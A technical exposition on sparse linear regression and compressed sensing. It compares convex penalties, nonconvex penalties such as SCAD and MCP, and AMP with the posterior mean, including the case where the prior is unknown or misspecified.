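Celentano and Montanari (2019), in *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*, asked how well any convex penalty can do, not just the LASSO's. They considered the linear model with independent Gaussian entries in D and convex penalties that do not change when the coefficients are reordered. The statistician knows the distribution of the coefficients and the noise level and may design the penalty around them, so the convex method has the same information as the Bayes-optimal one.

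Let R_cvx(v) be the smallest error that any such penalty achieves on separate readings with noise v, and let v_cvx be the largest v at which alpha v − Delta is below R_cvx(v). The theorem states that, as N grows, every penalty in the class has an error of at least

    alpha v_cvx − Delta

This has the same form as the two equations above, with the best convex denoiser in place of soft thresholding or the posterior mean.

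When alpha is at most 1, the proof requires the average slope of the resulting denoiser to stay below alpha as the penalty weight becomes large. Separable penalties with a single minimum, such as L1, satisfy this condition, since a heavy L1 penalty sets nearly everything to zero. Strongly convex penalties also satisfy it, as do sorted L1 norms such as SLOPE, which penalize larger coefficients more, under mild conditions on their weights. Celentano and Montanari think the bound holds without the condition.

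R_cvx(v) is never below mmse(v), so the argument used for the LASSO puts v_cvx at or above the largest fixed point of the posterior-mean equation. AMP with the posterior mean stops at that point. The errors therefore satisfy

    Bayes-optimal error ≤ Bayes-AMP error ≤ error of the best convex penalty

outside a negligible set of values of alpha and Delta. The left inequality is strict exactly when the problem is in the hard region. The condition for the right one involves the slope of the denoiser.

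Celentano and Montanari regard the ordering as evidence for the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm beats Bayes-AMP in this problem. The ordering rules out only one class of competitors, although this class contains most of the methods statisticians use.

### How convexity limits the denoiser

For one reading r, the penalized estimate x satisfies x + pen'(x) = r. If the penalty is convex, pen' never decreases, so r rises by at least as much as x does, and the denoiser has slope at most one. If a convex penalty couples the coefficients, the vector of estimates still moves no further than the vector of readings.

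The posterior mean can be steeper. Its slope, Var(x | r)/v, exceeds one when r is consistent with both a zero and a nonzero x, and so leaves more uncertainty about x than the noise alone would. In the scalar example with rho = 0.1 and v = 0.04, the slope reaches about 2.6 near r = 0.6, where x goes from probably zero to probably nonzero and the estimate rises quickly.

For this example, we can find the best denoiser with slope at most one by minimizing its average squared distance to the posterior mean. The solution follows the posterior mean up to a reading of about 0.27, where the posterior mean is only 0.012. Above that, it subtracts a constant 0.25 from every reading that occurs in practice. This is almost exactly soft thresholding, and its error is only a fraction of a percent lower than that of soft thresholding.

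Knowing the distribution of the nonzero coefficients thus barely improves a convex method here. Without that knowledge, even a denoiser of unrestricted shape gains only about 9 percent, so the large improvement requires both knowing the distribution and using a denoiser steeper than a convex penalty allows.

### When a convex penalty is good enough

Gribonval and Machart prove that the penalty that yields the posterior mean is convex exactly when the density of the readings is log-concave, so in that case the slope limit does not rule out the posterior mean. Celentano and Montanari prove that, with noise present, convex penalties can match Bayes-AMP if and only if the readings at AMP's final effective noise have a log-concave density. Convex penalties can match the Bayes-optimal error if and only if the same condition holds at the Bayes-optimal effective noise.

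To build the penalty that achieves this, let pen be Gribonval's penalty, whose scalar estimate at noise v is m(r). The relation between threshold and penalty weight for the LASSO extends to other denoisers, and in the Bayes-optimal case the factor alpha − b becomes Delta/v. The full problem is then to minimize

    (1/2) ||y − D x||² + (Delta/v) × [pen(x_1) + ... + pen(x_N)]

We can check the formula on a Gaussian signal of variance one, where pen(x) = v x²/2. The formula then gives the penalty Delta × x²/2 for each coefficient, which is ridge regression with the correct weight.

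If the signal's density is log-concave, the readings also have a log-concave density at every noise level, because adding Gaussian noise preserves log-concavity. A convex penalty can then reach the Bayes-optimal error at all measurement ratios, except possibly a few isolated ones. This applies to the Laplace distribution, although the penalty that reaches that error is not L1.

Bernoulli–Gaussian readings with density 0.1 have a log-concave distribution only when v is above about 1.1. At alpha = 0.5, this requires a noise variance of about 0.47, nearly five times the variance that the signal contributes to a measurement. At the running example's noise level, Delta = 0.012, log-concavity requires alpha below about 0.09. At that threshold, the Bayes-optimal error is 0.087, against 0.1 for guessing zero everywhere, so the convex method matches it only because neither recovers much.

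Celentano and Montanari prove this pattern in general. If the signal's density is not log-concave, there is a measurement ratio above which every convex penalty has a strictly larger error than the Bayes-optimal estimator. They explain that more measurements open the gap because more data lets an estimator exploit more of the structure of the signal's distribution, and doing so takes nonconvex methods.

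Other work has looked for optimal convex M-estimators, which minimize a convex loss that measures misfit, a convex penalty or the sum of both. Celentano and Montanari describe two examples. Bean, Bickel, El Karoui and Yu (2013) changed the loss instead of the penalty, and constructed convex losses that match the Bayes-optimal error in settings where a convex method can do so. Advani and Ganguli (2016) studied optimal convex M-estimators with methods from statistical physics.

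### Two simulations

The first experiment of Celentano and Montanari has no noise. The true code has 2,000 coefficients, of which 70 percent are 0, 15 percent are 0.2 and 15 percent are 1, and it is measured 740 times. The convex method searches the smallest convex set that contains every reordering of the true code. This is the tightest convex relaxation of the constraint that the code has the right values in an unknown order.

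| Result over 500 trials | Convex method | Bayes-AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recoveries | 0 | 495 |
| Median error, relative to the signal's variance | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Theoretical lower bound on that error | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The convex method comes about as close as the bound permits, so a cleverer convex penalty would not have helped.

The second experiment adds noise. A tenth of the coefficients are +1, a tenth are −1 and the rest are zero, and a convex penalty optimized for this signal competes with Bayes-AMP at several noise levels:

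- At alpha = 0.45, the convex penalty matches Bayes-AMP, and both are substantially worse than the Bayes-optimal error.
- At alpha = 0.5 and 0.6, the convex penalty is worse than Bayes-AMP, which is itself worse than the Bayes-optimal error.
- At alpha = 0.75, Bayes-AMP is Bayes-optimal at every noise level, and the convex penalty is worse.

The slope condition explains the tie at 0.45. For such a signal, the posterior variance of a coefficient peaks at about 0.25, when 0 and 1 are equally likely. The slope therefore exceeds one only if v is below about 0.25, and at 0.45 AMP stops before the effective noise gets that low.

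The curves for convex penalties in this experiment are bounds for penalties that act on each coefficient separately. Celentano and Montanari conjecture that the bound is the same for all convex penalties that do not depend on the order of the coefficients.

### The size of the gap, and one extra step

At a low signal-to-noise ratio the gap closes quickly, because the noise blurs the distribution of the coefficients until only its lowest moments matter. If snr is the variance of a coefficient divided by Delta, the gap is at most of order snr² as snr goes to zero, with a constant that contains the squared third moment of the signal. For symmetric signals this constant is zero and the gap is at most of order snr³. The bound is then approximately

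    variance × (alpha × snr)³ × (K − 3)² / 6

where K is the kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. K is 3 for a Gaussian signal, for which ridge regression is optimal, and 3/rho for a Bernoulli–Gaussian one. The bound isn't tight. At density 0.1 and alpha = 0.5, the gap is exactly zero once Delta exceeds 0.47.

With many measurements per coefficient, the gap is at least the scalar gap R_cvx(v) − mmse(v) at v = Delta/alpha, up to a correction of order 1/sqrt(alpha). Interference between coefficients becomes negligible, leaving only the measurement noise. The bound is informative when the noise Delta grows in proportion to alpha. If Delta were fixed, the scalar errors would shrink like 1/alpha and the correction would be larger than the gap. For density 0.1 and Delta/alpha = 0.04, the scalar gap is about 0.0029, or 36 percent of the Bayes-optimal error.

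Celentano and Montanari suggest a way to recover part of this loss with little extra computation, which is to solve the convex problem, form the decoupled readings from its solution, and apply the posterior mean to them once. In the running example, the readings from the LASSO solution have v = 0.051, and applying the posterior mean to them gives an error of 0.0105. This recovers a little over half of the difference between the LASSO's 0.0136 and the Bayes-optimal 0.0081. They conjecture that with many measurements this single step approximately closes the gap to Bayes-AMP. They also suspect that it tolerates a misspecified model better than Bayes-AMP, whose convergence on finite problems is very sensitive to the distribution of the matrix.

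## Nonconvex penalties: L0, Lp, SCAD and MCP

A convex penalty cannot produce a denoiser with slope above one, and in the noisy example this limit prevented nearly all of the possible improvement over the LASSO. Nonconvex penalties avoid the limit, but their objectives can have false minima. With 500 noiseless measurements of 1,000 coefficients, L1 minimization recovers up to 193 nonzeros and AMP with the posterior mean recovers about 317. The best nonconvex penalties reach about 300 on Bernoulli–Gaussian signals.

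### The penalties and their estimators

The L0 penalty adds a fixed amount w to the objective for every nonzero coefficient. For a single observation r of a coefficient x, minimizing (1/2)(r − x)² plus this penalty over x gives hard thresholding, which returns r if |r| exceeds sqrt(2w) and zero otherwise. The positive half of this function is the JumpReLU activation used in some sparse autoencoders.

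The Lp penalty, w |x|^p with p between 0 and 1, lies between L0 and L1. Its slope is infinite at zero, so moving the estimate slightly away from zero always increases the objective, and the estimate jumps when the input crosses a threshold. *A Unified Primal Dual Active Set Algorithm for Nonconvex Sparse Recovery* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for the threshold and for the estimate just above it. Dividing the second by the first shows that the estimate jumps from zero to 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) times the threshold. The jump equals the full threshold for L0, two thirds of it for p = 1/2, and zero for L1.

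Fan and Li designed SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) in 2001 to avoid both the jump and the bias on large coefficients. It equals the L1 penalty near zero, bends over, and then stays flat:

    pen(x) = lambda |x|                                      if |x| ≤ lambda
             (2 a lambda |x| − x² − lambda²) / (2(a − 1))    if lambda < |x| ≤ a lambda
             (a + 1) lambda² / 2                             if |x| > a lambda

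MCP (minimax concave penalty), which Zhang introduced in 2010, equals lambda |x| − x²/(2a) up to |x| = a lambda and is constant beyond that, so its slope starts to fall as soon as |x| rises above zero. SCAD and MCP both approach the L1 penalty as a goes to infinity. In the noiseless problem, which minimizes the total penalty subject to y = D x, multiplying an L1 penalty by a constant doesn't change the solution. But lambda does affect the solution for SCAD and MCP, because it sets the coefficient size at which the penalty levels off.

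Decoupling again reduces the problem to one reading r per coefficient, now with a weight s on the penalty. Minimizing (1/2)(r − x)² + s pen(x) gives the SCAD estimator:

    eta(r) = 0                                                 if |r| ≤ s lambda
             r − s lambda sign(r)                              if s lambda < |r| ≤ (1 + s) lambda
             [(a − 1) r − s a lambda sign(r)] / (a − 1 − s)    if (1 + s) lambda < |r| ≤ a lambda
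             r                                                 if |r| > a lambda

So SCAD soft-thresholds small readings, leaves large ones alone, and connects the two regimes with a line of slope (a − 1)/(a − 1 − s), which is above one. The formula requires s to be smaller than a − 1. The user does not choose s, because AMP computes it on every pass from the average slope b of the denoiser:

    s_{t+1} = s_t × b_t / alpha

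The table compares the estimators on readings like those of the scalar example (rho = 0.1, v = 0.04). Each penalty has a threshold of 0.3, and SCAD and MCP have s = 1 and a = 3.

| Reading r | Posterior mean | Soft (L1) | Hard (L0) | Lp, p = 1/2 | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.597 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.644 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
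| 1.0 | 0.961 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.923 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.968 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The MCP estimator is the firm thresholding rule from the scalar comparison. If it returns zero for readings below 0.42 and leaves readings above 0.78 unchanged, its average squared error in this example is about 0.0083 by numerical integration, compared with 0.0080 for the posterior mean and 0.0109 for the best soft threshold. Its gain over soft thresholding is much larger here than against the worst possible signal because the two cutoffs fit where the nonzero values lie.

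### Replica results for L0 and L1

Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka (2009), in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization*, used the replica method to calculate when minimizing the Lp penalty subject to y = D x recovers a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal. They treated p = 0, 1 and 2:

- For p = 1, the largest recoverable density at alpha = 0.5 is 0.19284, and the smallest measurement ratio at density 0.5 is 0.83129. Their formula is the one that state evolution gives for the Donoho–Tanner threshold.
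- For p = 0, recovery succeeds whenever alpha exceeds rho, which is the information-theoretic threshold.
- For p = 2, recovery needs alpha = 1, so the penalty gains nothing.

The L1 value was checked by solving small problems, with N from 10 to 30 and a million trials for each size. Extrapolating to infinite N gave 0.83165.

The L0 result assumes replica symmetry, and Kabashima and colleagues show that this assumption fails. In the notation of AMP, their stability condition reads

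    Avg[ eta'(r)² ] < alpha

where eta' is the slope of the denoiser. To see where it comes from, suppose that two runs of AMP on the same data have estimates that differ by a small mean square d per coefficient. Their readings then differ by d/alpha, and the denoiser multiplies this by its average squared slope. If the result is larger than d, the runs drift apart and AMP never settles. For soft thresholding, the squared slope is 0 or 1, so its average is the fraction of readings above the threshold, and the condition holds exactly when L1 minimization succeeds.

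A denoiser with a jump violates the condition. Two nearly equal readings sometimes fall on opposite sides of the jump, and their estimates then differ by its full height. This happens with probability proportional to sqrt(d), which is much larger than d when d is small. Kabashima and colleagues did not compute the cases with p between 0 and 1, but the same difficulty arises there because every Lp penalty with p below 1 produces a jump.

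A follow-up, *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010), found the same instability for all rotationally invariant matrices.

The L1 limit is also the same for all of these matrices. In *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Compressive Sensing*, Bereyhi, Müller and Schulz-Baldes (2017) found that, with measurement noise, the replica-symmetric formula mispredicts the error of the L0 penalty when compression is strong, and that a formula with one step of symmetry breaking stays valid over a wider range.

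### The recovery limit for SCAD and MCP

SCAD and MCP have continuous estimators, so their replica-symmetric solution can be stable. Sakata and Obuchi (2019), in *Perfect reconstruction of sparse signals with piecewise continuous nonconvex penalties*, calculated when the true code is a stable fixed point. Their condition is a small change to the L1 calculation. Near the true code, soft thresholding has a squared bias of tau² on every nonzero coefficient, in units of the noise variance, where tau is the threshold in noise standard deviations. SCAD has that bias only where its penalty is as steep as at zero. Averaging over the nonzero coefficients replaces tau² with q tau², where

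    q = Avg[ pen'(X)² ] / lambda²     (X a nonzero coefficient)

and the limit becomes

    alpha_c = minimum over tau of  rho (1 + q tau²) + 2 (1 − rho) [ (1 + tau²) Phi(−tau) − tau phi(tau) ]

For L1, q is 1 and the formula gives the Donoho–Tanner threshold. For SCAD, q falls as lambda shrinks, because more of the nonzero coefficients lie on the flat part of the penalty. The threshold tau can then rise and remove more of the false nonzeros. Solving the formula for a = 3 and alpha = 0.5 gives:

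| Penalty | q | Largest density with a stable true code |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.193 |
| SCAD, lambda = 1 | 0.87 | 0.206 |
| SCAD, lambda = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.285 |
| SCAD, lambda = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.370 |
| SCAD, lambda = 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.469 |

As lambda goes to zero, the limit approaches rho = alpha, the same as for L0. At lambda = 0.1 it already exceeds the 0.317 that AMP with the posterior mean can reach.

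### Divergence instead of a trapping state

Even when a stable fixed point exists, AMP with a small lambda usually doesn't reach it. When AMP with the posterior mean fails, it stops at a second fixed point with a larger error. Sakata and Obuchi found no such fixed point for SCAD and MCP. For given lambda and a, there is no sudden transition between competing solutions, but AMP can diverge.

A run with alpha = 0.5, rho = 0.28, lambda = 0.1 and a = 3 shows how this happens. It starts with E = 0.28 and s = rho/alpha = 0.56. The noise in the readings has standard deviation 0.75, while the threshold s lambda is only 0.056. About 95 percent of the readings exceed the threshold in magnitude, and those above 0.3 are left unchanged. The denoiser therefore removes almost no noise, and the error roughly doubles. The denoiser's average slope is close to 1, so s doubles as well. After two iterations s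 is above a − 1 = 2, and the SCAD estimator is no longer defined.

AMP succeeds only from starting points within a region around the true code, called the basin of attraction, which shrinks as lambda decreases. For dense signals at alpha = 0.5, Sakata and Obuchi found that the initial error must be at most of order 10^-2 for lambda = 0.1 and 10^-5 for lambda = 0.01. Starting from all zeros gives an error of about 0.3, which is too large in both cases. For L1 minimization above its threshold, AMP succeeds from any starting point.

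### Nonconvexity control

Sakata and Obuchi reach the basin of the true code by changing the penalty during the run. With a large lambda, SCAD is close to L1 and AMP does not diverge. If the density is above the limit for that lambda, the individual estimates keep fluctuating, but E and s settle at constant values. Each reduction in lambda changes these values only slightly, so the previous state is a good starting point for the next step. If the density is not too high, the state eventually enters the basin and the error goes to zero.

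They tested this on a signal of 100,000 coefficients with alpha = 0.5 and rho = 0.28. They started AMP from zero with lambda = 1 and a = 3, then lowered lambda by 0.1 every 20 passes until it reached 0.1. AMP followed the state evolution prediction and recovered the signal. L1 minimization fails at this density, and so does AMP with lambda fixed at 0.1.

The procedure fails when there is a range of lambda with no usable fixed point. At rho = 0.32 this gap runs from 0.212 to 0.553. A run that lowers lambda from 1 diverges when it reaches the gap, and where fixed points reappear below it, the basin is too small to help. *Perfect reconstruction of sparse signals using nonconvexity control* (Gu, Sakata and Obuchi, 2026) reports that at alpha = 0.5 the gap opens at a density of about 0.297. Changing a alters this density limit by less than 0.001. The true code is stable over a wider range of lambda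 and a with MCP than with SCAD, but MCP's limit under this procedure is about 0.01 lower. Sakata and Obuchi conclude that the shape of the penalty could still be improved.

Statisticians use a similar idea with noisy data. Huang and colleagues solve the penalized problem for a large lambda, then lower lambda in small steps, starting each time from the previous solution. They prove that, under conditions on the dictionary, the solutions approach the true coefficients, and they report that their method runs several times faster than glmnet, a widely used LASSO solver.

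### Survey propagation for L0

Where replica symmetry fails, AMP's equations have very many solutions, which form separate clusters. Survey propagation handles this by tracking a distribution over the solutions instead of a single one. Physicists developed it for random satisfiability problems, in which one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy many constraints. Approximate survey propagation (ASP) is the version for problems in which every measurement involves every variable. It adds the Parisi parameter, which sets how strongly the average over solutions favors those with a low cost.

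Barbier, Lucibello and colleagues (2023), in *Compressed sensing with ℓ0-norm*, applied approximate survey propagation (ASP) to the L0 penalty. Physicists usually set the Parisi parameter to the value at which the complexity falls to zero, because clusters of lower cost typically don't exist. The complexity is the logarithm of the number of clusters at a given cost, divided by N. As the L0 weight goes to zero, ASP recovers the true signal above a critical measurement ratio. Below that ratio, it ends in one of many well-separated clusters of codes that fit the measurements exactly but have too many nonzeros.

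They also derived a simpler algorithm without the Parisi parameter. It uses a smoothing parameter xi to round off the jump in hard thresholding, and setting xi = 0 restores the jump.

Smoothing matters because hard thresholding alone does not work. Barbier, Lucibello and colleagues (2024), in *The phase diagram of compressed sensing with ℓ0-norm regularization*, ran AMP and a gradient method with hard thresholding on signals with N = 5,000 and density 0.6. Both matched the theory when started at the true signal but diverged from random starting points. The true signal is the best solution of the L0 problem whenever alpha exceeds rho, but these algorithms cannot find it without prior knowledge of it.

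The 2023 paper describes the ASP threshold as very close to that of AMP with the posterior mean, and calls this surprising because L0 uses so little information about the signal. At density 0.6, however, the ASP threshold is about 0.83, only about halfway between the thresholds that the exact recovery formulas give for L1 minimization (0.894) and AMP with the posterior mean (0.771).

### Symmetry breaking for SCAD

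Gu and colleagues combined ASP, which they call one-step replica symmetry breaking AMP (1RSB-AMP), with SCAD and nonconvexity control. They expected an improvement because the region where ordinary AMP diverges lies entirely within the phase where replica symmetry fails.

In their algorithm, the estimate of a coefficient is a weighted average of SCAD estimates at randomly shifted inputs:

    m = Avg_z[ eta(u) exp(l g(u)) ] / Avg_z[ exp(l g(u)) ],    u = h + sqrt(c) z

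Here h is the reading in rescaled units, z is a standard Gaussian, l is the Parisi parameter, and c measures how far apart the clusters are. The function g(u) is large when the penalized problem for one coefficient has a good solution. When c is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary SCAD estimate. They show that c must be zero whenever recovery is perfect, since otherwise the average is biased.

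The zero-complexity rule was not usable here because the complexity was negative at one setting and had the wrong curvature at another, and theory allows neither. Gu and colleagues could not tell whether numerical error or the one-step approximation was responsible. Instead, they tried values of l from 0 to 20 for each lambda and kept the one for which AMP diverges over the smallest range of densities. At l = 0 the boundary of the diverging region was almost the same as for ordinary AMP.

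With alpha = 0.5 and a = 3, the limits compare as follows:

| Method | Largest recoverable density |
|---|---|
| L1 minimization | 0.193 |
| SCAD, ordinary AMP with nonconvexity control | 0.297 |
| SCAD, 1RSB-AMP with nonconvexity control | 0.302 |
| AMP with the posterior mean, as Gu and colleagues report it | 0.309 |
| AMP with the posterior mean, from the state evolution formula | 0.317 |

The last two rows should agree, but they differ for unclear reasons. Depending on which is right, ordinary AMP with SCAD closes 84 to 90 percent of the gap between L1 minimization and the posterior mean, and symmetry breaking raises this to between 88 and 94 percent. For 1,000 coefficients, symmetry breaking allows about five more nonzeros.

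The simulations support the predicted limit. With N = 3,000, a run at density 0.302 recovered the signal and a run at 0.303 diverged. Gu and colleagues also ran 100 random instances for each density and system size. At densities between the two SCAD limits, ordinary AMP succeeded less often as N grew, while 1RSB-AMP succeeded more often. The theory behind the algorithm is less secure, because its estimates of individual coefficients never converged in the phase where recovery fails. Gu and colleagues think an exact description would need further steps of symmetry breaking.

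### Why the penalties come close, and what they assume

None of these algorithms can beat AMP with the posterior mean, because each applies a function to one Gaussian observation at a time and the posterior mean is the best such function. This includes 1RSB-AMP, whose estimate is also a function of a single Gaussian observation.

They come close because SCAD can approximate the whole posterior-mean curve, including the steep middle part that a convex penalty cannot match. Sakata and Obuchi also cite work that interprets SCAD and MCP as Bernoulli–Gaussian priors with a large variance.

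The penalties still require some information about the signal. The value of lambda at which SCAD levels off has to match the size of the nonzero coefficients, so nonconvexity control sweeps through a range of values. Starting too high mainly increases running time. 1RSB-AMP requires more information, because Gu and colleagues compute l for each lambda from state evolution equations that assume a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal of known variance. L1 minimization requires no such information in the noiseless problem.

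Success is easy to verify when alpha exceeds rho, because the uniqueness argument for exact recovery guarantees that a noiseless solution with fewer than M nonzeros is the true code.

All of these experiments used Bernoulli–Gaussian signals, which favor nonconvex penalties. If the nonzeros are +1 or −1 instead, AMP with the posterior mean needs only about 10 percent fewer measurements than L1 minimization at density 0.1, and no choice of lambda, a or l can save more than that.

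## Recovery when the prior is unknown or wrong

AMP with the posterior mean comes close to or beats every alternative so far, but the theory assumes that the distribution that generated the signal is known, and in practice it never is. L1 minimization does not need this distribution in the noiseless problem. A fair comparison therefore depends on how much worse the Bayesian method performs when its prior is a guess, and how much of the true prior it can learn from the data.

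### Without noise, a spike at zero is enough

Suppose the true code has density rho, but the estimator assumes a different density rho_a and a Gaussian for the nonzero values, whatever their real distribution. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) showed that a sample from this wrong posterior still equals the true code, with probability tending to one, whenever alpha exceeds rho. The spike-counting argument for exact recovery is a short form of the paper's proof, and the longer form shows why errors in the prior do not affect the result.

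If we allow each measurement a small error of standard deviation epsilon, the total posterior weight of all codes at mean squared distance d per coefficient from the true code is the product of two factors.

1. **The fit to the data.** Over random dictionaries, each residual of such a code is Gaussian with variance d. The average likelihood of one measurement is therefore proportional to (epsilon² + d)^(−1/2), and M measurements give (epsilon² + d)^(−alpha N/2).
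2. **The prior.** For small d, the zeros have to stay zero, which costs a factor 1 − rho_a each. The rho N nonzero values have to stay within about sqrt(d) of their true values, which costs a factor proportional to rho_a × sqrt(d) each. The product is d^(rho N/2) times a constant to the power N.

The logarithm of the weight, divided by N, is then

    constant + (rho/2) ln d − (alpha/2) ln(epsilon² + d)

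At a fixed distance d from the true code, the log-probability per coefficient stays finite as epsilon goes to zero. At d of about epsilon², it grows like (alpha − rho) ln(1/epsilon), so if alpha exceeds rho, the neighbourhood of the true code ends up with all the probability. The assumed density affects only the constant term. Assuming 0.01 when the true density is 0.1 lowers that constant by 0.14, while at alpha = 0.5 the growing term is 1.8 for epsilon = 0.01 and 5.5 for epsilon = 10^-6.

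Averaging over dictionaries can only overestimate the typical weight. This is enough for codes far from the truth, where the proof needs only an upper bound. Near the truth, Krzakala and colleagues need a lower bound, which they get because the columns of D at the nonzero positions are linearly independent when alpha exceeds rho. They describe their proof as an outline. The rigorous proof by Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari covers the case where the prior is correct.

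For the argument to hold, the assumed prior must give positive density to the values that occur. A prior confined to values between −1 and 1, for example, rules out a code containing 1.5. The prior must also have a spike (a point mass) at zero. Without one, all N coefficients have to be within sqrt(d) of the truth, so rho becomes 1 in the formula and recovery requires alpha above 1. The Laplace prior has no such spike, so a sample from its posterior misses the true code at every alpha below 1, even where the posterior's mode, the L1 solution, equals the true code.

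Knowing the distribution of the nonzeros can still lower the recovery limit. If the nonzeros are +1 or −1, an estimator with the correct prior can in principle recover the signal below alpha = rho, but one that assumes they are Gaussian cannot.

### What the wrong prior does to AMP

Exact sampling is impractical, and AMP is less forgiving. With a wrong prior, the posterior variance that AMP computes separates from its actual squared error, and Krzakala and colleagues track both:

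    E_{t+1} = Avg[ ( m(X + sqrt((Delta + E_t)/alpha) G ; u_t) − X )² ]
    V_{t+1} = Avg[ c(X + sqrt((Delta + E_t)/alpha) G ; u_t) ],     u_t = (Delta_a + V_t)/alpha

Here m and c are the posterior mean and variance under the assumed prior, Delta_a is the assumed measurement noise, and X comes from the true distribution. The readings contain noise of variance (Delta + E_t)/alpha, but the denoiser uses u_t as the variance. An implementation can partly avoid this mismatch by estimating the effective noise from the size of its residuals, and the figures below are for an implementation that does this.

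Krzakala and colleagues computed the AMP threshold for several kinds of signal while the algorithm assumed unit-variance Gaussian nonzeros and the correct density. In most cases the threshold rose slightly. For nonzeros of +1 and −1, they found a narrow range of settings in which L1 minimization succeeds and AMP fails. Density 0.1 is an example, by numerical integration:

| Nonzero values (100 among 1,000) | AMP, right prior | AMP, Gaussian prior | L1 minimization |
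|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 208 measurements | 208 | 329 |
| +1 or −1 | 297 | 348 | 329 |

Assuming Gaussian nonzeros saves 121 measurements when the assumption is right and costs 19 when the values are really +1 and −1.

An error in the scale can do far more damage. Suppose that in the noiseless running example, AMP's prior gives the nonzeros variance 0.01 when the true variance is 1. On the first pass the readings have noise variance 0.2, twenty times the assumed variance of a nonzero. The denoiser therefore treats the readings as almost entirely noise and returns values close to zero, so the error falls by about 1.4 percent and then stops falling. L1 minimization recovers the code from the same 500 measurements, and its success does not depend on the scale, because multiplying the signal by a constant multiplies the L1 solution by the same constant.

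Spatially coupled matrices remove most of the dependence on the prior in the noiseless case. In a 2011 paper, Krzakala and colleagues tested them on a signal of 10,000 coefficients with density 0.4 and nonzeros of +1 and −1. AMP recovered the signal exactly at alpha = 0.6 even though it assumed Gaussian nonzeros, whereas L1 minimization would need 0.75. They also reconstructed two standard test images from their wavelet coefficients, whose values are far from Gaussian.

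### With noise, the prior always matters

When the measurements contain noise, epsilon cannot go to zero and the likelihood never overwhelms the prior. The scalar example (density 0.1, variance 1, noise variance 0.04) gives an idea of the cost. Each row shows the error of the posterior mean under a different assumed prior, by numerical integration:

| Assumed prior | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0080 |
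| Density 0.05 | 0.0083 |
| Density 0.2 | 0.0085 |
| Variance 100 | 0.0098 |
| Density 0.01 | 0.0102 |
| Variance 0.01 | 0.070 |
| Best soft threshold, for comparison | 0.0109 |

The posterior mean still works well when the assumed density is wrong, and it outperforms the best soft threshold even when that density is ten times too low. Overestimating the variance does little harm, but underestimating it can do a lot, because a prior that is too narrow shrinks large coefficients toward zero. All of these losses are somewhat larger in the linear model, where errors in one coefficient add noise to the estimates of the others.

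When the prior is too narrow, the posterior variance also understates the error. With an assumed variance of 0.01, the average posterior variance is about 0.0015, while the actual squared error is 0.070. For weak signals, Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) prove in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* that one-dimensional summaries of the posterior are approximately Gaussian, with limits that depend heavily on the chosen prior. They also compute how often credible intervals contain the true value under any misspecified prior.

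By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the influence of the prior vanishes as data accumulate, provided there are many more observations than unknowns. *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out* (2026) shows that when the two grow in proportion, the posterior of a few coefficients is the assumed prior multiplied by a Gaussian factor, so the prior's effect persists in the limit. This result also holds when the assumed prior differs from the true one. Decoupling gives a posterior of the same form, with the Gaussian factor given by the reading r.

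Proofs about the error under a wrong prior are much scarcer than proofs for the matched case, because the Nishimori identity fails. *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch* (Barbier, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the limiting squared error for a Gaussian prior when the true distribution of the coefficients is unknown. The assumed noise density can be any log-concave function that meets some technical conditions. The error depends on the true coefficients only through their mean square, so this estimator does no better on a sparse code than on a dense one with the same mean square.

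If the assumed noise is also Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian, and its mean and mode both equal the ridge estimate. This Bayesian method has no spike in its prior, and it does much worse than L1 in the noisy running example (Delta = 0.012), where the best ridge estimate has an error of 0.059, against 0.0136 for the LASSO and 0.0081 for the Bayes-optimal estimator.

The theorem of Barbier and colleagues relies on a log-concave posterior, which a spike at zero rules out. When a spike-and-Gaussian prior is wrong, the evidence therefore comes from state evolution for AMP and from the replica method, which assumes replica symmetry without a general justification outside the matched case. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists Bayesian methods in this regime as a direction for future study.

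### Learning the prior by expectation maximization

The N measurements contain information about the prior because all their coefficients come from the same distribution. Expectation maximization (EM) alternates between estimating the code under the current prior and refitting the prior to that estimate. The goal is to find the prior parameters that maximize Z, the normalizing constant of the posterior, because Z is the probability of the measurements given those parameters.

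Krzakala and colleagues fit four parameters, namely the density, the mean and variance of the nonzero values, and the noise level. After each AMP pass, let p be the average inclusion probability over all coefficients, a_i the estimates and c_i their posterior variances. The updates are

    rho_new   = (1 − rho_a) × p / (1 − p)
    mean_new  = (sum of a_i) / (N rho_a)
    var_new   = (sum of (c_i + a_i²)) / (N rho_a) − mean²
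    Delta_new = (Delta + E) / (1 + V/Delta_a)

The last line is the large-N form. The algorithm computes Delta + E from its residuals, so it does not need the true noise level.

The first rule stops changing the density estimate rho_a when it equals p. With the right prior, this holds automatically because inclusion probabilities average to the true density. In the running example without noise, an initial guess of 0.05 gives p = 0.061 on the first pass, and the rule raises the estimate to about 0.06. As the noise in the readings falls on later passes, zeros and nonzeros become easier to tell apart and the updates become more accurate. The noise rule stops when the noise assumed in the denoiser, Delta_a + V, equals the noise in the readings, Delta + E.

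The implementation starts from a density of alpha/10, mean zero and variance one. It moves each parameter only halfway to its new value to prevent instabilities, and never lets the density exceed alpha. The average of y² is close to the noise variance plus rho times the mean square of the nonzeros, so the measurements also give an estimate of the signal's scale. Krzakala and colleagues recommend using this estimate to set the initial variance when the signal is far from unit scale, which avoids the failure described above.

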